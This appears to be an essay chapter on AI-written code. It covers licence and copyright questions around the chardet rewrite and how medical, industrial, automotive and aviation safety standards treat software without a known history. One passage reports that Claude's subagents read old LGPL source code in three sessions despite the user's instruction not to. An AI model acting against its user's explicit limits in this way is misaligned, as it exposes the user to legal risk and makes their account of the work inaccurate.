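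The usual way to avoid a program's licence is a clean-room rewrite. One group studies the old program and describes what it does, and a second group, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from the description. Copyright protects how a program is written but not its function, so the old licence does not apply to the new program.

Blanchard's first defence resembled this. In a statement quoted by Willison, he said he had started from an empty repository without the old source code and had told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. He later went through the transcripts and found that this account was incomplete. Claude had chardet in its training data, and its subagents (helper sessions that Claude starts for parts of a task) had read old source code in three sessions despite his instructions, Blanchard reports in *chardet rewrite controversy*. This is one of the best practical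 arguments for keeping trace logs, because Blanchard ran the rewrite himself and his honest account of it still left things out.

People who know these licences well disagree about the result. The Free Software Foundation said that a model can't do a clean-room rewrite of code it has already ingested. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to use the LGPL, because nobody had identified protected material from the old versions in it (quoted in Willison, 2026). JPlag, a tool for detecting copied code, found less than 1.3% structural similarity between the old and new versions.

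Fontana's argument is stronger than the Foundation's on the evidence so far. Reading the old code makes copying more likely, but it isn't copying. The JPlag score supports his argument but doesn't prove it, because a program with low average similarity can still contain a copied function. In a program of 10,000 lines, 1.3% is 130 lines.

A rewrite can also lack copyright protection. In the United States, work generated purely by AI gets no copyright, and the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to that rule in March 2026. Taylor Wessing points out that a company that puts the MIT licence on purely AI-generated code may own nothing it could license. It also couldn't stop a competitor from copying the code. It is still uncertain how much human direction is enough to change this, and no top EU court has ruled on it.

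Companies may have taken on this risk without noticing, because a routine update replaced the LGPL version of chardet with the MIT one. The hospital team should check whether any dependency changed its licence during a sudden rewrite. If one did, the team could stay on the last version with the old licence, or use the new version and still follow the old terms. Those terms matter mainly when the company gives copies of the software to customers, and they aren't very demanding for an unmodified Python library.

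### Why testing can't replace a known history

Engineers in safety-critical industries had to decide what to do about software with a missing history long before AI could write it. Testing can show that such software is moderately reliable, but not that it meets the highest levels of reliability.

If a program fails at a constant rate of *λ* times per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*λt*). The rule for sampling files then applies to hours, so ruling out a rate of *λ* with 95% confidence takes about 3/*λ* hours without a failure. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a large aircraft's system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with the same confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure.

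| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one system | Time with 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| One in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,200 years | 34 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure raises the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers fix the fault, they have a new program, so strictly speaking they have to start testing again. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in 1993 that nobody could establish such rates by testing.

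In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed how little a good record promises. If all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has only an even chance of surviving another *t*:

∫ *t*e^(−*λt*) · e^(−*λt*) d*λ* = *t*/(2*t*) = 1/2.

A thousand perfect hours therefore justify some confidence in the next ten but very little in the next million.

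Cars could partly avoid this problem, because a million cars that each run for 300 hours a year would reach three billion hours in ten years. But the software would have to stay the same, the conditions would have to match those of future use, and somebody would have to notice every failure. Faster testing doesn't solve the problem either. Bun's 100 billion fuzzing runs are good at finding faults, but their results can't be converted into a failure rate because the inputs are selected to break the program, not to match the proportions that users would supply.

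Safety standards therefore ask for evidence of how people specified, designed and checked the software. If that evidence is missing, they accept certain substitutes.

### Software of unknown provenance in medical devices

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for ready-made software that was not developed for the device and for earlier software without adequate development records. SOUP is a normal part of most devices. Chen (2026), in *SOUP IEC 62304 Compliance Guide for Medical Device Manufacturers*, lists Linux, hardware drivers and encryption modules as examples.

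Forecasting bed demand probably isn't a medical function, so suppose the team also inherits an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein. The pump uses an old library of unknown origin to turn a prescribed dose into a flow rate. The team would have to:

1. list the library with its exact version;
2. state what the pump needs it to do, for example calculate the flow rate to within 0.1%;
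3. check any published list of its known faults;
4. work out how its failure could hurt a patient;
5. add protection, such as a separate circuit that stops the pump above a safe rate, and test that it works.

Some of these steps are compulsory only if a failure could injure someone. Fire Arrow's *IEC 62304 and the Backend Layer* recommends generating the list automatically from the build system, because lists kept by hand soon go out of date.

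AI-written code without records seems to fit the second part of the definition of SOUP. A manufacturer might therefore label all its AI-written code as SOUP to skip the normal development steps. A 2015 amendment to the standard blocks the most extreme version of this, because it doesn't allow the device's software as a whole to be SOUP.

The same amendment added a route for legacy software, meaning products that were legally on the market before their makers had the evidence now required. The manufacturer reviews complaints and incidents from past use, compares the existing records with the standard, fills the gaps that matter for safety, and justifies continued use in writing. This is close to what an inheriting team needs, but it requires a record of actual use, which pump software that a model wrote last month would not have.

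### Industrial equipment and cars

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, offers three routes for reusing existing software. Route 1S requires proof that the original developers followed the standard. Route 2S accepts a documented history of successful operation in similar conditions. Route 3S allows an assessor to judge software whose developers didn't follow the standard, if someone can now supply a precise specification, a description of the design, evidence of verification and an analysis of how the software could fail.

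ISO 26262, the related standard for cars, lets a company qualify an existing component by specifying what it does, testing it in normal and faulty conditions, and listing its known faults. It also accepts field data showing that a component is "proven in use". The amount of data required depends on the safety level, which runs from ASIL A to ASIL D. ASIL D, the most demanding, requires 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident, which is fewer than the three billion above only because ISO 26262 accepts 70% confidence.

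| Standard | Route | Accepted in place of a known history |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | SOUP | Stated requirements, lists of known faults, protection against failure |
| IEC 62304 | Legacy software | Records of past use, filled gaps, a written justification |
| IEC 61508 | Route 2S | A long record of operation in similar conditions |
| IEC 61508 | Route 3S | A later assessment of specification, design and verification |
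| ISO 26262 | Component qualification | A specification, tests and a list of known faults |
| ISO 26262 | Proven in use | Field data and a record of changes |

Route 3S seems the best fit for inherited AI-written code, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the code or on years of use. It also takes a lot of work, since somebody has to understand the program well enough to write the missing specification, which means rebuilding much of what Naur called its theory. A specification that a model derives from the code alone would only restate what the code does, including its mistakes.

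### Tool qualification in aviation

Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, deals most directly with programs that write or check other programs. It sets 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic. Engineers have to trace code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise it thoroughly. For instance, if a decision in the code depends on several conditions, the tests must show that each one can change the outcome by itself.

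A company that uses a tool to replace or shorten any of this work must qualify the tool unless it verifies the tool's output. A companion document, DO-330, describes five levels of tool qualification, the strictest of which applies to a tool that could put an error into Level A software. The developers of such a tool need evidence comparable to the evidence for Level A software, including a full set of requirements for the tool. It is hard to see how anyone could provide this for a large language model.

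The practical alternative is to leave the model unqualified and check everything it writes against the same objectives as human-written code. This is close to the artifact view, but with a much stricter standard for judging the work. It also limits the savings from AI, since writing the code is a small part of the cost of producing certified software.

Using AI to do the checking as well is a harder problem. If an AI reviewer's approval replaces a human review, the reviewer becomes a tool that could miss an error, so it needs qualification too. The required qualification level is lower, but the company must still state what the reviewer detects and show that it detects it. The best reviewer in the Django test accepted 45% of the wrong changes at high effort, so a reviewer like that could add to human review but not replace it.

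### What regulators have said about AI-written code

Regulators have written much more about AI inside products than about products whose code AI wrote. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI. In November 2025, Europe's aviation safety agency proposed detailed AI trustworthiness rules for machine learning in aviation systems. The standards bodies ISO and IEC included the use of AI to develop safety functions in a joint technical report in 2024, but a technical report sets no requirements.

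*How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared*, by the consultancy Innolitics, calls code that no human has read "Dark Code". It reports that many regulatory consultants think a device built with such code can't get FDA clearance, because the code is opaque, depends on unverified packages and can't be traced to requirements. Innolitics sells help with clearance, so it has a financial interest in the question.

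The consultants' objections are reasonable, but they apply to any code with these defects, including code that human contractors left without notes. A manufacturer can answer most of them by tracing every function to a requirement and showing convincing tests.

### Linux in a car

Linux is a good test of these rules, because thousands of people wrote it without following a safety standard and an unknown share of recent changes were made with AI help. Suppose a carmaker wants to use Linux to draw the instrument display, including the warning light for brake failure, and has rated that light ASIL B.

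Proven in use fits Linux badly because the kernel changes so quickly. ASIL B needs 120 million hours without an incident, which 100,000 cars running for 300 hours a year would reach in four years. But a new version of Linux appears about every two months, and version 7.3 had more than 18,000 commits before its final release. A carmaker that kept the same version long enough to reach the required hours would miss four years of security fixes. Component qualification also fits badly, because nobody has a complete specification of a kernel with tens of millions of lines of code.

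One solution is to avoid relying on Linux for safety. Linux draws the warning light, and a small, separately certified program compares the image on the screen with the signal from the brakes. If they disagree, or if Linux stops responding, the program turns on a backup light. ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on Linux in safety applications, has studied this kind of design. With this design, the engineers need strong evidence for perhaps a few thousand lines of code. They must also show that Linux can't interfere with the monitor, for example by running the monitor on its own processor.

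The carmaker can also buy the evidence. Red Hat announced in 2025 that its Linux-based operating system for cars had received ASIL B certification from exida. The supplier freezes a version, limits what customers may use it for, and maintains the safety case as it makes changes. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured driver could still claim against the carmaker, and also against Red Hat if its component was defective, but not against the volunteers who wrote the faulty code.

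Losing the Assisted-by tag does the carmaker little harm, since none of these routes requires a record of AI authorship. AI matters more when a safety case relies on the kernel's history, such as how rarely serious faults got through review in 2020. Such a case assumes that people still write and review patches in much the same way, which is now doubtful and is harder to test without the tag.

The monitor avoids this problem because it works the same way whoever wrote the kernel. However, it needs a safe state to fall back on. A car can switch to a backup warning light, but it can't switch off the steering at motorway speed, so steering software needs much stronger evidence of its own.
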